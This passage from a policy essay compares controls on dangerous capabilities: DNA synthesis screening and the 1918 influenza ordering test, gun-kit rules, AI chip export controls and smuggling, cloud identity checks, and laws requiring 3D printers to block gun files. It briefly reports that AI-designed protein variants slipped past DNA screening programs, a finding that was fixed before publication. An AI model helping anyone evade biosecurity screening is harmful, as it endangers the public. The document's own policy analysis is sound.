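Share of capacity is also the wrong measure here, because a small company that checks nobody hardly affects the total but could still supply a dangerous buyer. Monrad and his co-authors at Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds biosecurity work, count companies instead. Their goal is for more than 80 per cent of companies supplying DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers by 2030.

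Companies that skip the checks save money, because when an order matches a sequence of concern, an expert has to review it and someone has to look into the customer. In the Popular Science article, James Diggans, then head of biosecurity at the large supplier Twist Bioscience and chair of the IGSC's board, called skipping this work "an unfair competitive advantage". The advantage grows as DNA gets cheaper, because screening then makes up more of the price. The Center for Health Security (2025), at Johns Hopkins University, notes that some US companies and many foreign ones skip screening to cut costs.

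Even a careful company may not know who its customer is. In many laboratories, all the researchers share one account, and distributors resell DNA to people the manufacturer never deals with. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium warns that if one company refuses an order, another that doesn't screen may fill it. Government guidance suggests reporting suspicious orders to the FBI, but the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (2024) found no formal mechanism for alerting officials.

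### The 1918 influenza test

The biotechnologist Kevin Esvelt (2024) described a test of these checks to a US Senate committee in *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*. With the FBI's approval, his team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed orders with 38 companies for DNA fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people. Thirty-six of the companies shipped the fragments, although the person placing the orders had no ties to influenza research.

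Neither the team nor the companies broke any law. The IGSC has responded to the general problem by asking Congress to regulate its members. Esvelt explained that the companies don't want to sell harmful DNA to unauthorised people, but nobody tells them which researchers and projects are legitimate. He therefore wants an independent public board to decide which laboratories should have access to which sequences. That would move the hardest part of customer screening from the seller to the state and make it much like licensing.

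This was a single test with one virus, and its headline result doesn't show whether the check on the order or the check on the buyer failed. It also didn't measure how easily somebody could then make a working virus. Esvelt estimates that about 30,000 people have the skills for that. The virologist Angela Rasmussen thinks there are far fewer, but she still supports screening. Despite its limits, the test shows that a buyer could easily find a seller, since only two of the 38 companies refused.

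A government with a large market could improve screening considerably. Buyers in the United States account for 30 to 40 per cent of the synthetic DNA sold worldwide, and foreign companies want their business. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, therefore expect US requirements to affect roughly half of global orders. Making these requirements law has broad support. Scientists, technologists and former officials, including Esvelt, signed the open letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* in June 2026.

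### Gun kits

Gun dealers in the United States must already run background checks on their customers. But for years, companies sold kits containing most of a gun's parts and an almost finished frame or receiver, the part that holds the firing mechanism. They sold these kits without serial numbers or background checks, arguing that a kit was not yet a firearm. The number of ghost guns (guns without serial numbers) that police sent to the federal government for tracing rose from about 1,600 in 2017 to more than 19,000 in 2021.

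Under a rule in force since August 2022, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) treats a kit as a firearm if the buyer can readily turn it into a working gun. It treats some partly finished frames and receivers the same way. Companies that sell these products must have a licence, add serial numbers and run background checks. The rule does not cover raw material, such as a block of metal or liquid plastic, that is not yet recognisable as part of a gun.

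Gun owners, companies and advocacy groups sued, arguing that the ATF had gone beyond the Gun Control Act of 1968. They won in the lower courts, but the Supreme Court let the ATF keep enforcing the rule during the appeal. On 26 March 2025, in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*, the Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two. The Act covers weapons that can readily be converted to fire, and Justice Gorsuch wrote for the majority that at least some kits meet that description. One such kit, Polymer80's "Buy Build Shoot", took about 21 minutes to assemble. Because the challengers had attacked the rule as a whole, the Court did not decide how unfinished a product must be to fall outside the Act.

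The figures since then are encouraging for kits, though not conclusive. Police sent about 27,500 suspected ghost guns for tracing in 2023, the first full year under the rule. That was 43 per cent more than in 2021, after a twelvefold rise over the previous four years. Guns last for decades, so those made from kits sold before the rule will keep turning up. When the Court ruled, the Associated Press (2025) reported, citing court documents, that ghost gun numbers had levelled off or fallen in several large cities, including New York, Los Angeles, Philadelphia and Baltimore. The rule probably contributed, along with state bans and lawsuits by cities against Polymer80, the best-known kit maker, which closed in 2024.

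Police recoveries of printed guns rose instead. Everytown for Gun Safety, which campaigns for stricter gun laws, collected figures from about twenty cities, where police recovered just over 30 printed guns in 2020 and more than 325 in 2024. These numbers are small next to the national total for ghost guns, and the increase began before the rule. Still, some people who can no longer buy a kit without a check may have turned to printing. The rule can't cover the shops that sell them a printer and a roll of plastic, because nobody could recognise those goods as a gun.

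### AI chips sold abroad

Since October 2022, exporters have needed a US licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. The exporter tells the Commerce Department what it is selling, to whom and for what use, and the department can refuse or set conditions. In January 2026 the department replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for some chips, including Nvidia's H200. One condition was that the Chinese buyer must have its own know-your-customer procedures, a banking term for identity checks on account holders.

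Nvidia sells many of its chips through server makers and distributors, so it often has no direct dealings with the final user. This makes customer screening harder, even though the market seems to suit it in other ways, with a few companies designing the chips and large businesses making up most of the buyers. A buyer that faces fewer questions, or is in a country where it needs no licence, can resell the servers to another buyer that would never have received them directly.

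Smugglers have done this on a large scale. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a CNAS report, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The *Financial Times* (2025) found that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after the United States tightened its controls that spring. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced a case against a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips. At around $30,000 a chip, that is about 5,000 chips, a small fraction of the CNAS median estimate for 2024.

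In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, he testified that he now believes smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, December 2026). He also maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company (Newsweek, *Jensen Huang hearing*, December 2026). If both are right, a seller can follow the rules and still not know where its products end up.

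The controls may still be worthwhile, because a government that wants millions of chips is worse off with 140,000 smuggled ones, which cost more and come without support from the manufacturer. This reasoning doesn't apply to a buyer who needs only one chip.

In October 2023 the US Commerce Department tightened the performance limits in its export controls, and the new limits covered the RTX 4090, then Nvidia's fastest gaming card. Nvidia responded with a slightly slower version for China. Anyone in the United States could still buy the original in a shop, because the rule depends on the chip's performance and the destination country, and places no requirements on domestic customers.

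### Renting chips

A person who can't buy chips may be able to rent them. Export controls on chips don't generally stop a foreign company from using chips in someone else's data centre, because no chip crosses a border. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The companies would also have had to report any foreign customer training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal did not apply to domestic customers. It relied partly on President Biden's order on AI, and it stalled once that order was revoked.

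The department issued narrower guidance that May on the warning signs cloud companies should look for. It also told them they may need a licence if they know a customer from China or certain other countries will train a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department control remote use of restricted chips as it controls exports.

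In principle, a cloud company can screen customers better than a shop can, because it deals with them for as long as they rent, sees how many chips they use and for how long, and can cut them off. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed using these advantages to identify customers who rent enough computing power to train a frontier model. Very few customers rent that much, so the scheme would affect almost none of the others.

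The scheme would also not affect anyone whose job is small enough for a home computer. An H100 working at 40 per cent of its rated 8-bit speed would need about 1,750 hours to do what one gaming card does in a year. At roughly $3 an hour, the price implied by Karpathy's $73 run, that would cost around $5,300. A university laboratory or a small company could easily spend that much, so the job's size would not draw attention.

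### The buyer of one gaming card

Manufacturers sell tens of millions of desktop graphics cards a year, mostly to people who want to play games. Someone who plans to train a dangerous model can buy the same cards in the same shops at the same price. Shops could ask every buyer for identification, and the number of sales need not prevent this, since the US background-check system for guns handles more than 25 million checks in a typical year. But gun checks rely on criminal convictions and other disqualifying records. No comparable record identifies people who might misuse a trained model, and there is no reason to expect most of them to have a conviction.

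Asking customers why they want a gaming card would not help much either. A shop cannot verify that a customer wants to play games, edit films or learn about machine learning, and someone with a dangerous project may want to do all of these too. DNA companies can tell from an order whether to ask about its purpose, but a shop can't, because orders for gaming cards all look alike. Most DNA customers order harmless sequences and face only a basic identity check, while a request for part of a dangerous virus prompts questions about the research.

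A general check would work badly, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a million people buy the fastest card in a year and ten of them intend to train and publish a dangerous model. Suppose also that the check catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags only one per cent of the other buyers, which would be remarkably accurate for a conversation at a shop counter. It would still flag about 10,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in a thousand of those flagged would be a real case. It would also miss one of the ten, and if that buyer succeeded in training and publishing a model, the other nine could download it.

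Shops could watch for large purchases instead. Using ten cards rather than one would bring a home training run forward by roughly one to two years, so a limit on cards per customer might delay the first such runs a little. But small film studios and research groups also buy ten cards at a time, and a patient buyer could collect them from different shops or second-hand. Gun controls have a similar gap, because federal law does not require a background check when a private owner sells a gun to someone in the same state.

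Cards already in people's homes limit what any rule about new sales could achieve. Suppose nobody could buy a faster card from today, so home training could get cheaper only through better methods. Without hardware gains of 49 per cent a year, an overall fourfold yearly fall in cost becomes 2.7-fold, and a tenfold fall becomes 6.7-fold. A run of GPT-4's size would then become feasible on an RTX 5090 owned today about 8.4 years from now instead of 6 at the slower rate, or 4.4 instead of 3.6 at the faster one. Even a complete halt to sales of better cards would therefore delay home training on this scale by between nine months and two and a half years. Customer screening would delay it less, because most buyers could still get the new cards.

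Barnett's proposal to limit direct sales to small buyers and steer them towards rented chips goes further than screening, because it would also deny the hardware to harmless customers. It would cause gamers and hobbyists a good deal of trouble and cover the small-scale computing that Sastry and colleagues wanted to exempt. In return, a dangerous buyer would have to deal with a company that keeps records and can end the contract. But that company would still see a $5,300 job from a customer with no criminal record, and it would have to examine the computation to find out whether the job was dangerous.

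## DNA synthesizers that must refuse a job

A device-level control makes a machine refuse, limit or report certain work. It checks the job instead of the customer, and does so every time someone uses the machine, even long after the sale. In November 2026 the United States adopted a policy requiring such a control in DNA synthesizers for federally funded laboratories. The policy has no results yet, but the conditions that made it possible are clear enough, and few of them hold for a desktop computer.

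### What the control needs

Someone first has to list the DNA sequences that the machine should refuse to make. These sequences of concern are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The machine, or a server it consults, has to recognise a listed sequence even if somebody has changed it a little. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* treats this as a test of membership in a set. The set contains short pieces of the listed sequences and of variants that would probably still function. It leaves out any piece that also occurs in harmless organisms or common laboratory tools, because otherwise the check would keep stopping ordinary research.

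Both the list and the recognition method go out of date. According to the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*, a team led by Microsoft researchers found that AI-designed variants of known proteins of concern could get past screening programs, and worked with four DNA companies to improve the programs before publishing. A synthesizer that never received the improvement would keep the weakness, so its screening also needs updates.

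The owner of a benchtop DNA synthesizer must not be able to remove its screening software easily. A company that sells DNA runs its screening software on its own computers, out of the customer's reach. A benchtop machine stays with the customer for years, so its engineers have to protect the software from tampering by the owner.

A rule for new synthesizers doesn't cover those already sold. Someone has to decide whether their owners must upgrade, register or hand in the machines, or may keep using them as before.

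### The machines on sale

Laboratories have been able to buy benchtop synthesizers since the 1980s, but the early chemical models made only single strands of DNA under 50 nucleotides, or genetic letters, long. (Double-stranded DNA is measured in base pairs because its nucleotides come in pairs.) Newer machines use enzymes, which produce less toxic waste and make the machines easier to operate.

*Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* (2024), a report by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found only one enzymatic model on sale, DNA Script's SYNTAX STX-200. It cost $292,000 and made strands of up to 120 nucleotides. Telesis Bio sold a $418,700 machine that joined short pieces of DNA but did not make them. Evonetix and Switchback Systems said they would sell machines that could make whole genes, but had given no price or date. Several other companies sold simpler devices limited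 to strands shorter than 80 nucleotides, and did not plan to raise that limit much.

In *Benchtop DNA Synthesis Devices*, a 2023 report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), Carter, Yassif and Isaac had put the limit somewhat higher, at 200. Both figures are far below the length of a pathogen's genome. Most viral genomes have between 10,000 and 200,000 base pairs, and bacterial genomes have more than a million. Anyone trying to make a pathogen would also face serious technical obstacles after obtaining the DNA.

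The concern is about later machines. After interviewing more than 30 experts, Carter and her co-authors thought it very likely that benchtop devices would reliably make 5,000 to 7,000 base pairs between 2025 and 2028. They thought 10,000 might be possible between 2028 and 2033. In 2024, professional forecasters from the platform Metaculus gave IFP the following estimates. The ranges cover the middle half of the forecast.

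| Question | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| When a machine that makes 5,000 base pairs goes on sale | September 2028 | August 2027 to May 2030 |
| When a machine that makes 10,000 base pairs goes on sale | July 2030 | July 2028 to January 2033 |
| Price of the cheapest 5,000-base-pair machine in 2030 | $190,000 | $112,000 to $298,000 |
| Machines sold worldwide that can make 1,000 base pairs | 92 | 17 to 297 |
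| Machines sold worldwide that can make 5,000 base pairs | 54 | 11 to 172 |

Neither forecast has been proven wrong so far, but the early end of NTI's range now looks too optimistic. In 2026 DNA Script was still selling the SYNTAX as a way to make single-stranded DNA in-house, according to SelectScience's *DNA Script expands on-demand DNA synthesis in India*.

Weak demand may hold the machines back as much as technical difficulty. Companies that sell DNA by mail already charge close to what it costs them to make, sometimes less, and can use the same enzymes and robots themselves. A laboratory that buys its own machine pays a large sum upfront and must keep buying chemical reagents, but it gets its DNA sooner and more privately. One Metaculus forecaster doubted that many laboratories wanted long sequences enough to pay for this. At the central estimates, worldwide spending on 5,000-base-pair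 machines would be only about $10 million.

### Checking on the machine or on a server

A benchtop synthesizer can check a requested sequence against a list stored inside it, or it can send the request to a server and wait for permission. Carter and colleagues recommended the second method wherever feasible, with the manufacturer checking the request before synthesis begins.

Some users object to connecting their machines to the internet at all. They may work in buildings where equipment has to stay offline, and a connected machine gives attackers a way in. A leaked sequence could also be expensive, since a successful vaccine can be worth billions of dollars. Confidentiality is one of the main reasons to buy a benchtop machine, so a safeguard that sends every sequence to the manufacturer removes part of what the customer is paying for. IFP reports the argument that compulsory connection would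 make the whole industry much less viable.

The case for a server is stronger, mainly because a machine on its own can only refuse a job. It can't alert anyone, so a user can keep trying without consequences. A server can detect repeated attempts and compare requests from different machines. It can also use the current list, whereas a disconnected machine has the list from its last update. Storing the list on the machine also gives every owner a copy. Under the US health department's 2023 guidance, any stored list must therefore be encrypted and impossible to extract.

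Cryptography can meet much of the confidentiality objection by allowing a server to screen sequences privately. Manufacturers could also collect usage data that reveals no sequences, and unusual patterns in that data could prompt questions. Peresson and Stadler (2026), in *Closing the implementation gap*, recommend that machines record and report details such as the user's credentials, the device's identity and the timing of requests, within the limits of European data-protection law.

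IFP describes a compromise for machines that must stay offline. The user submits the sequence to a screening server from another computer. If the server approves it, it issues a digital certificate for that one sequence, and the user carries the certificate to the machine on a physical token. SecureDNA, a Swiss screening organisation, has already installed this system on benchtop devices.

Requiring a certificate also makes the machine refuse any job without permission, instead of making anything that its stored list doesn't identify as dangerous. An out-of-date list on the machine therefore no longer matters.

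### The US policy of November 2026

The White House issued its National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6) on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the 90-day deadline set by President Trump's order of May 2025. Everyone who receives federal money for life-science research, directly or through another institution, will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop synthesizers, from certified companies called Adherent Suppliers. The health and agriculture departments will keep a public list of these companies, according to the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions.

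To qualify, a supplier must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides to a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep its records for at least eight years. The 2024 framework that NSTM-6 replaces would have lowered the screening threshold from 200 nucleotides to 50 in October 2026, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. The framework let suppliers keep records for only three years if eight would have been an undue burden.

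The rule for benchtop machines is stricter than any before it. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised. The policy allows limited offline use only under conditions that NIST has verified. This permission-first design is now a condition of sale to a large group of buyers. The health department's 2023 guidance had only recommended that manufacturers identify sequences of concern before synthesis. Under the 2024 framework, manufacturers would have had to screen sequences from October 2026, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Key Policies*, but they would have vouched for their own compliance. The replacement therefore delays mandatory screening by about a year and adds an outside check.

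NIST will do most of that checking. It will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for choosing them, and test screeners and suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them. A single university team ran the test with 1918 influenza fragments. Under NSTM-6, the government will run such tests, and a supplier's certification will depend on the results. The policy also lets screeners report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, while suppliers report any concerns they can't resolve.

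The policy penalizes the buyers. It ties compliance to federal payments under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. A violation can end a grant immediately and bar the recipient from federal funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to control purchases centrally. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days and apply in full from October 2027.

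A public list of certified suppliers helps honest laboratories comply, but it also helps a malicious buyer narrow the search for a company that doesn't screen. Monrad and colleagues, the biosecurity funders, want to keep such buyers from easily finding out which companies might let an order through. The list poses less of a risk if every supplier has to screen, which NSTM-6 does not require.

### Private buyers and scarce funds

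The policy applies only to recipients of federal research money. Private companies, privately funded laboratories and individuals can buy from any supplier. The policy encourages wider use but does not require it. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about 25 per cent of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding. A supplier with both kinds of customer may find it simpler to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private customers has little reason to screen anyone. A future president can also revise the policy, as happened to the 2024 framework.

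Biosecurity experts gave the policy a qualified welcome in a *Science* report, which 王 (2026) summarised for Chinese readers in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but pointed out that NIST has a lot to do quickly and may not get the money. The policy makes NIST's duties subject to available funding. Kevin Esvelt, who ran the influenza test, expects the policy to make misuse harder and to give biosafety officers at research institutions far more work. He criticised the 50-nucleotide floor for leaving shorter pieces unexamined. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that researchers can alter DNA in many ways without synthesizing it from scratch, and controls on synthesizers do not affect those methods. She would spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

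### Machines already sold

Another problem Gronvall raised is that the policy covers only new machines. 王 reports that the policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs for old ones but does not require it.

DNA synthesizers without a required control can stay in use long after a rule mandates it for new machines. Suppose that sales are steady and each machine lasts ten years. Five years after the rule takes effect, half of all machines in use still lack the control. If sales instead grow by 30 per cent a year, the proportion falls to about a fifth, but nearly four-fifths of the original uncontrolled machines are still running, because most of them were fairly new when the rule began. Somebody looking for an unrestricted machine benefits from the number that remain, whatever their share of the total.

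Peresson and Stadler propose different rules for new and old machines in Europe. Manufacturers would have to build screening into new models before selling them. Owners of older machines would get more time to comply, and could add an external screening module, install new firmware if the design allows it, or have their institution check each request before it reaches the machine. Machines near the end of their lives might be exempt if the institution supervised them more closely. This is workable for a university with a biosafety office but would do little about machines resold privately, which is why the Arms Control Association wants sellers to report every transfer to a government agency.

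For DNA, the timing is still fairly good. The machines laboratories already own mostly make short strands, and the Metaculus range for the arrival of machines that make 5,000-base-pair strands begins only two months before the policy applies in full. If the forecasts are right, most of the more worrying machines will reach the market after the rule takes full effect. Old machines are also few enough to replace. Buying back a hundred at the SYNTAX's listed price would cost about $29 million.

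### Bills in Congress and rules abroad

Only legislation can extend the US requirement to private buyers. In January 2026, Republican Senator Tom Cotton and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, the bill would require every company that sells synthetic DNA to US customers to screen, and would set up audits and adversarial tests. A second bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197, went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on 31 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th) Congressional Activities* (2026).

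S. 3741 covers more buyers than NSTM-6 but is apparently weaker on benchtop synthesizers. The Effective Altruism Forum post *AI can already evade DNA synthesis screening* objects that the bill does not require continued screening of what these machines make after they are sold. The owner would then in effect have a DNA supplier that screens nothing. The bill also allows but does not require the government to set up a system for comparing orders across suppliers. NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills into one that covers every provider, reseller and benchtop manufacturer, whoever the customer is.

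NTI hopes for a law early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. A more modest bill, H.R. 3029, has gone further. It would have the government develop technical standards for screening, and it moved from the House to the Senate in July 2026, according to BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service.

The European Union may be the first to impose a general duty to screen. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require all businesses selling or making synthetic DNA in the EU to screen. Mehta and Hopkins expect it to be adopted in 2027, with fines of up to 5 per cent of a company's annual worldwide revenue. Peresson and Stadler write that the proposal's list of controlled products includes benchtop equipment capable of making sequences of concern. They cite a RAND Europe estimate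 that compulsory screening would benefit Europe by €4.6 billion a year, compared with €193 million for voluntary measures. Such estimates depend heavily on how likely the analysts think a catastrophe is.

Britain's October 2024 screening guidance also covers benchtop machines, but compliance is voluntary. A New Zealand bill that would make screening compulsory has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms. China has no national screening policy, though large Chinese suppliers such as BGI belong to the industry's screening consortium. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of the more than 700 known DNA suppliers worldwide have screening that an outsider can identify.

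Export controls are the only kind of binding rule that already applies to benchtop synthesizers in many countries. The United States and the other members of the Australia Group, which coordinates governments' controls on chemical and biological exports, require licences for machines that can make more than 1,500 bases. DNA Script's 120-nucleotide machine falls well below that threshold. Like export controls on AI chips, these controls can fail when products are resold. Telesis Bio, which makes a DNA-joining machine called the BioXp, disclosed that distributors and resellers had sold some of its products into embargoed countries.

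### What carries over to desktop AI hardware

NSTM-6 depends on there being few manufacturers. As with AI chips, only a handful of companies make advanced benchtop synthesizers, so a government can tell all of them what to build.

A SYNTAX DNA synthesizer costs more than a hundred times as much as a top gaming card, and the typical buyer is a laboratory with a purchasing department and a biosafety officer. The US government can influence many of these laboratories through their grants, but it has no such leverage over someone who buys a gaming card for use at home. A law could still bind the card's manufacturer directly, as S. 3741 would bind DNA companies, but no institution would monitor the machine after the sale.

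DNA synthesizers also need a steady supply of reagents. The 2023 guidance asks manufacturers to screen customers who buy reagents made specially for these machines, and IFP proposes tracking reagents from one owner to the next, as the United States does with prescription drugs. A manufacturer could in principle stop supplying a machine whose owner had removed the control or refused to update it. A graphics card needs only electricity, so its maker has no supply to cut off. A government could not easily buy back the old cards either, because ten million of them at $2,500 each would cost $25 billion.

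American DNA companies had a commercial reason to support mandatory screening, since it would end the cost advantage of competitors that don't screen. Leaders of such companies signed the open letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. A company that makes gaming graphics cards doesn't yet pay to check its customers' computing jobs, so a similar rule would add an expense without giving it a competitive advantage.

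The list of forbidden jobs is the hardest part of DNA screening to transfer to AI chips. A DNA request specifies exactly what the machine will produce, so a screener can compare it with a list of known pathogens before synthesis begins. A training job consists of a program and data, and its danger depends on what the finished model can do, which even the developer usually finds out by testing the model afterwards. The chip performs the same kinds of arithmetic for a harmless model as for a dangerous one, and much of the same arithmetic for a game. If every job required permission, the chip would not have to recognise dangerous ones, but someone would still have to decide which jobs to approve, without a list like the one DNA screeners use.

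## 3D printers that must refuse to make guns

A 3D printer can cost as little as a few hundred dollars, far less than a DNA synthesizer. Many companies make them, and much of their software is open source, so anyone can read and change it. *First-of-its-kind law in New York* (Lieb, 2026) cites a trade association's estimate that the number of printers worldwide has grown from 30,000 in 2012 to more than 3 million. In 2026 New York and California passed laws requiring new printers to refuse to make guns, but the requirement applies only once somebody establishes that this is technically possible, which nobody has done yet.

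### How a printer receives a job

A program called a slicer divides a 3D model of an object into thin layers and converts them into a list of movements for the printer. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that opposes the new laws, shows a simple rectangular part whose list ran to 173,490 lines. A typical line is an instruction to move the nozzle from one point to another while pushing out plastic. The printer carries out the lines in order and has no representation of the finished object.

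A check for gun parts could therefore run in the printer's built-in software (its firmware), in the slicer on the user's computer, or on a remote server. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) analyses a June draft of the bill that described two designs. In one, the firmware checks every file before printing. In the other, the printer accepts instructions only from one approved slicer, which checks the files.

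### New York's law

New York's governor signed the printer law on 27 May 2026 as part of the state budget, according to LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026). The law's text, *S. 9005--C / A. 10005--C* (New York State Legislature, 2026), bars anyone from selling or delivering a 3D printer in the state unless it has "blocking technology", which prevents a job from starting until an algorithm has checked the file and determined that it would not produce a gun or an illegal gun part. Illegal parts include unfinished frames and receivers, other major components, and devices that turn a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun. The law also covers machines that carve objects out of a block of material.

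Requiring 3D printers to refuse to make guns looks like the new US rule for DNA synthesizers, under which a machine makes nothing without permission. But a printer's permission would come from software that has to recognise guns, so any gun design the software missed would be allowed too.

The ban on sales starts only after several other steps. Two state agencies and the State University of New York had 90 days to convene a working group of experts in fields such as 3D printing, digital security and gun regulation. The group then has a year to recommend minimum standards, and the state's criminal justice division has another nine months to write the rules. The ban begins a year after the division issues them. If every step takes the full time allowed, the ban will begin in about May 2029. If the group concludes that blocking technology is not feasible, the state does not have to write any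 rules until the group decides otherwise.

The division may also build a library of gun designs, including scans of seized guns, for companies developing the software. It must protect the library from theft and misuse, since the files would help anyone who wanted to print a gun.

The attorney general can sue to stop unlawful sales and recover money from them, and anyone harmed by a violation can sue for damages. The law also sets a civil penalty of $5,000 per product, but the penalty applies to "gun industry members" and "qualified products", which the statute defines by reference to guns, ammunition, gun parts and gun files. If this wording is read literally, the penalty may not apply to an ordinary printer company.

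### California's missing standard

The California bill, AB 2047, became weaker as it moved through the legislature. The successive digests in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) show that an early version would have had the state certify detection algorithms. By June, manufacturers only had to attest that each model had the technology. The justice department would still have written the standards by September 2028, and the sales ban would have begun in December 2029. The June version also set penalties of up to $25,000 per violation and made it a crime to disable the technology in order to make guns.

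Legislative staff doubted that the department could do this. According to the California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 2047* (2026), they found no existing performance standard for such software and were unsure whether the department had the expertise to write one, or even to judge one written by somebody else. They had heard that ASTM International, a private organisation that publishes industrial standards, would issue one a few months before the department's deadline.

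In August, legislators made the requirement depend on ASTM publishing a standard for blocking technology. The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), requires the department to check for one every quarter, starting no later than July 2027. If ASTM has published a standard that demonstrates the technology is feasible, the department has two years to issue its own rules, and the sales ban begins a year after that. If ASTM has not published a standard by 1 July 2029, the department can stop checking and the ban never takes effect.

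Governor Newsom signed the bill on 26 September as part of a package of gun laws (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence*, 2026). If ASTM publishes in mid-2028, as the staff expected, the ban should begin by about mid-2031.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| What the printer must refuse to make | Guns, frames and receivers, major components, machine-gun conversion parts | Guns and machine-gun conversion devices |
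| Who decides whether it is feasible | A state working group | The justice department, from an ASTM standard |
| Start of the sales ban | About May 2029, if the group finds it feasible | About mid-2031, if ASTM publishes in mid-2028 |
| Penalties | Court orders, restitution and damages; a $5,000 penalty tied to gun businesses | None stated |
| Exemptions | Licensed gunsmiths, with the attorney general's approval | Printers used only for film and stage props; the department may add others |
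| Printers people already own | Owners may keep them, but not sell or deliver them without the technology | Owners may keep them, but not sell them without the technology |

*California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* (2026), from Fabbaloo, a trade publication that opposes the bill, speculates that senators did not want to vote against a gun-safety measure and so left it to ASTM to kill the bill. The lack of any standard seems enough to explain why they left the matter to ASTM, though both explanations could be true. After the bill passed, Fabbaloo's *California AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Passes Legislature, Awaits Governor’s Decision* called an ASTM standard very unlikely. That contradicts what legislative staff had heard in June, and neither account reports how far ASTM has got.

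A headline in *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law* (Morales, 2026) describes existing machines as exempt. This is true in that nobody has to modify or give up a printer, but the final text omits the June version's express permission to resell old printers privately.

Washington State considered a similar requirement in *House Bill 2321* (2026), which defined the detection algorithm in almost the same words as New York's law. The bill would have applied from July 2027 but never left committee, and BillTrack50's *WA HB2321* (2026) lists it as dead on 12 March. Twelve days later the governor signed a companion bill, HB 2320, according to NRA-ILA's *Washington* (2026). NRA-ILA, the NRA's lobbying arm, considers that law a severe restriction on 3D printers, but Fabbaloo's *HB 2320 Advances in Washington While Broader 3D Printer Control Bill Stalls* explains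 that the law is about the user's intent and has little effect on ordinary printing.

### The case for an imperfect block

Supporters of these laws don't expect them to stop everyone. Under the June version of the California bill, the standards could not require software to catch every gun file. Supporters argue that most people take the easiest route, so making it harder reduces the number of guns. In *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*, Farrar calls this a bet on friction. Many people who download a design and press print may give up if the printer refuses.

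Everytown for Gun Safety, which sponsored the California bill, is especially worried about teenagers. One of its examples is a San Jose teenager arrested with two printers and 27 finished or nearly finished guns. Making these guns without a licence is already a crime in California, but the police usually find out after the guns are made. The California Police Chiefs Association supported the bill because a block on the printer would take effect before a gun is made.

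How much a block would achieve depends on which people it deters. Suppose 1,000 people would print guns in a year: 990 would make one each, and the other ten would make 100 each to sell. If the block deters 700 of the people who would make one gun, but none of the sellers, it stops 70 per cent of the people but only about 35 per cent of the guns. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how many people would give up. But someone who makes guns for a living has more reason than a curious teenager to look for a way around the block.

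Supporters also argue that manufacturers won't add a block unless the law makes them. A block costs money, annoys customers when it wrongly refuses a print, and would persuade few people to choose a printer. A rule that covers every manufacturer removes the disadvantage of going first. Farrar expects New York and California together to be a large enough market that companies would add the block to printers sold everywhere.

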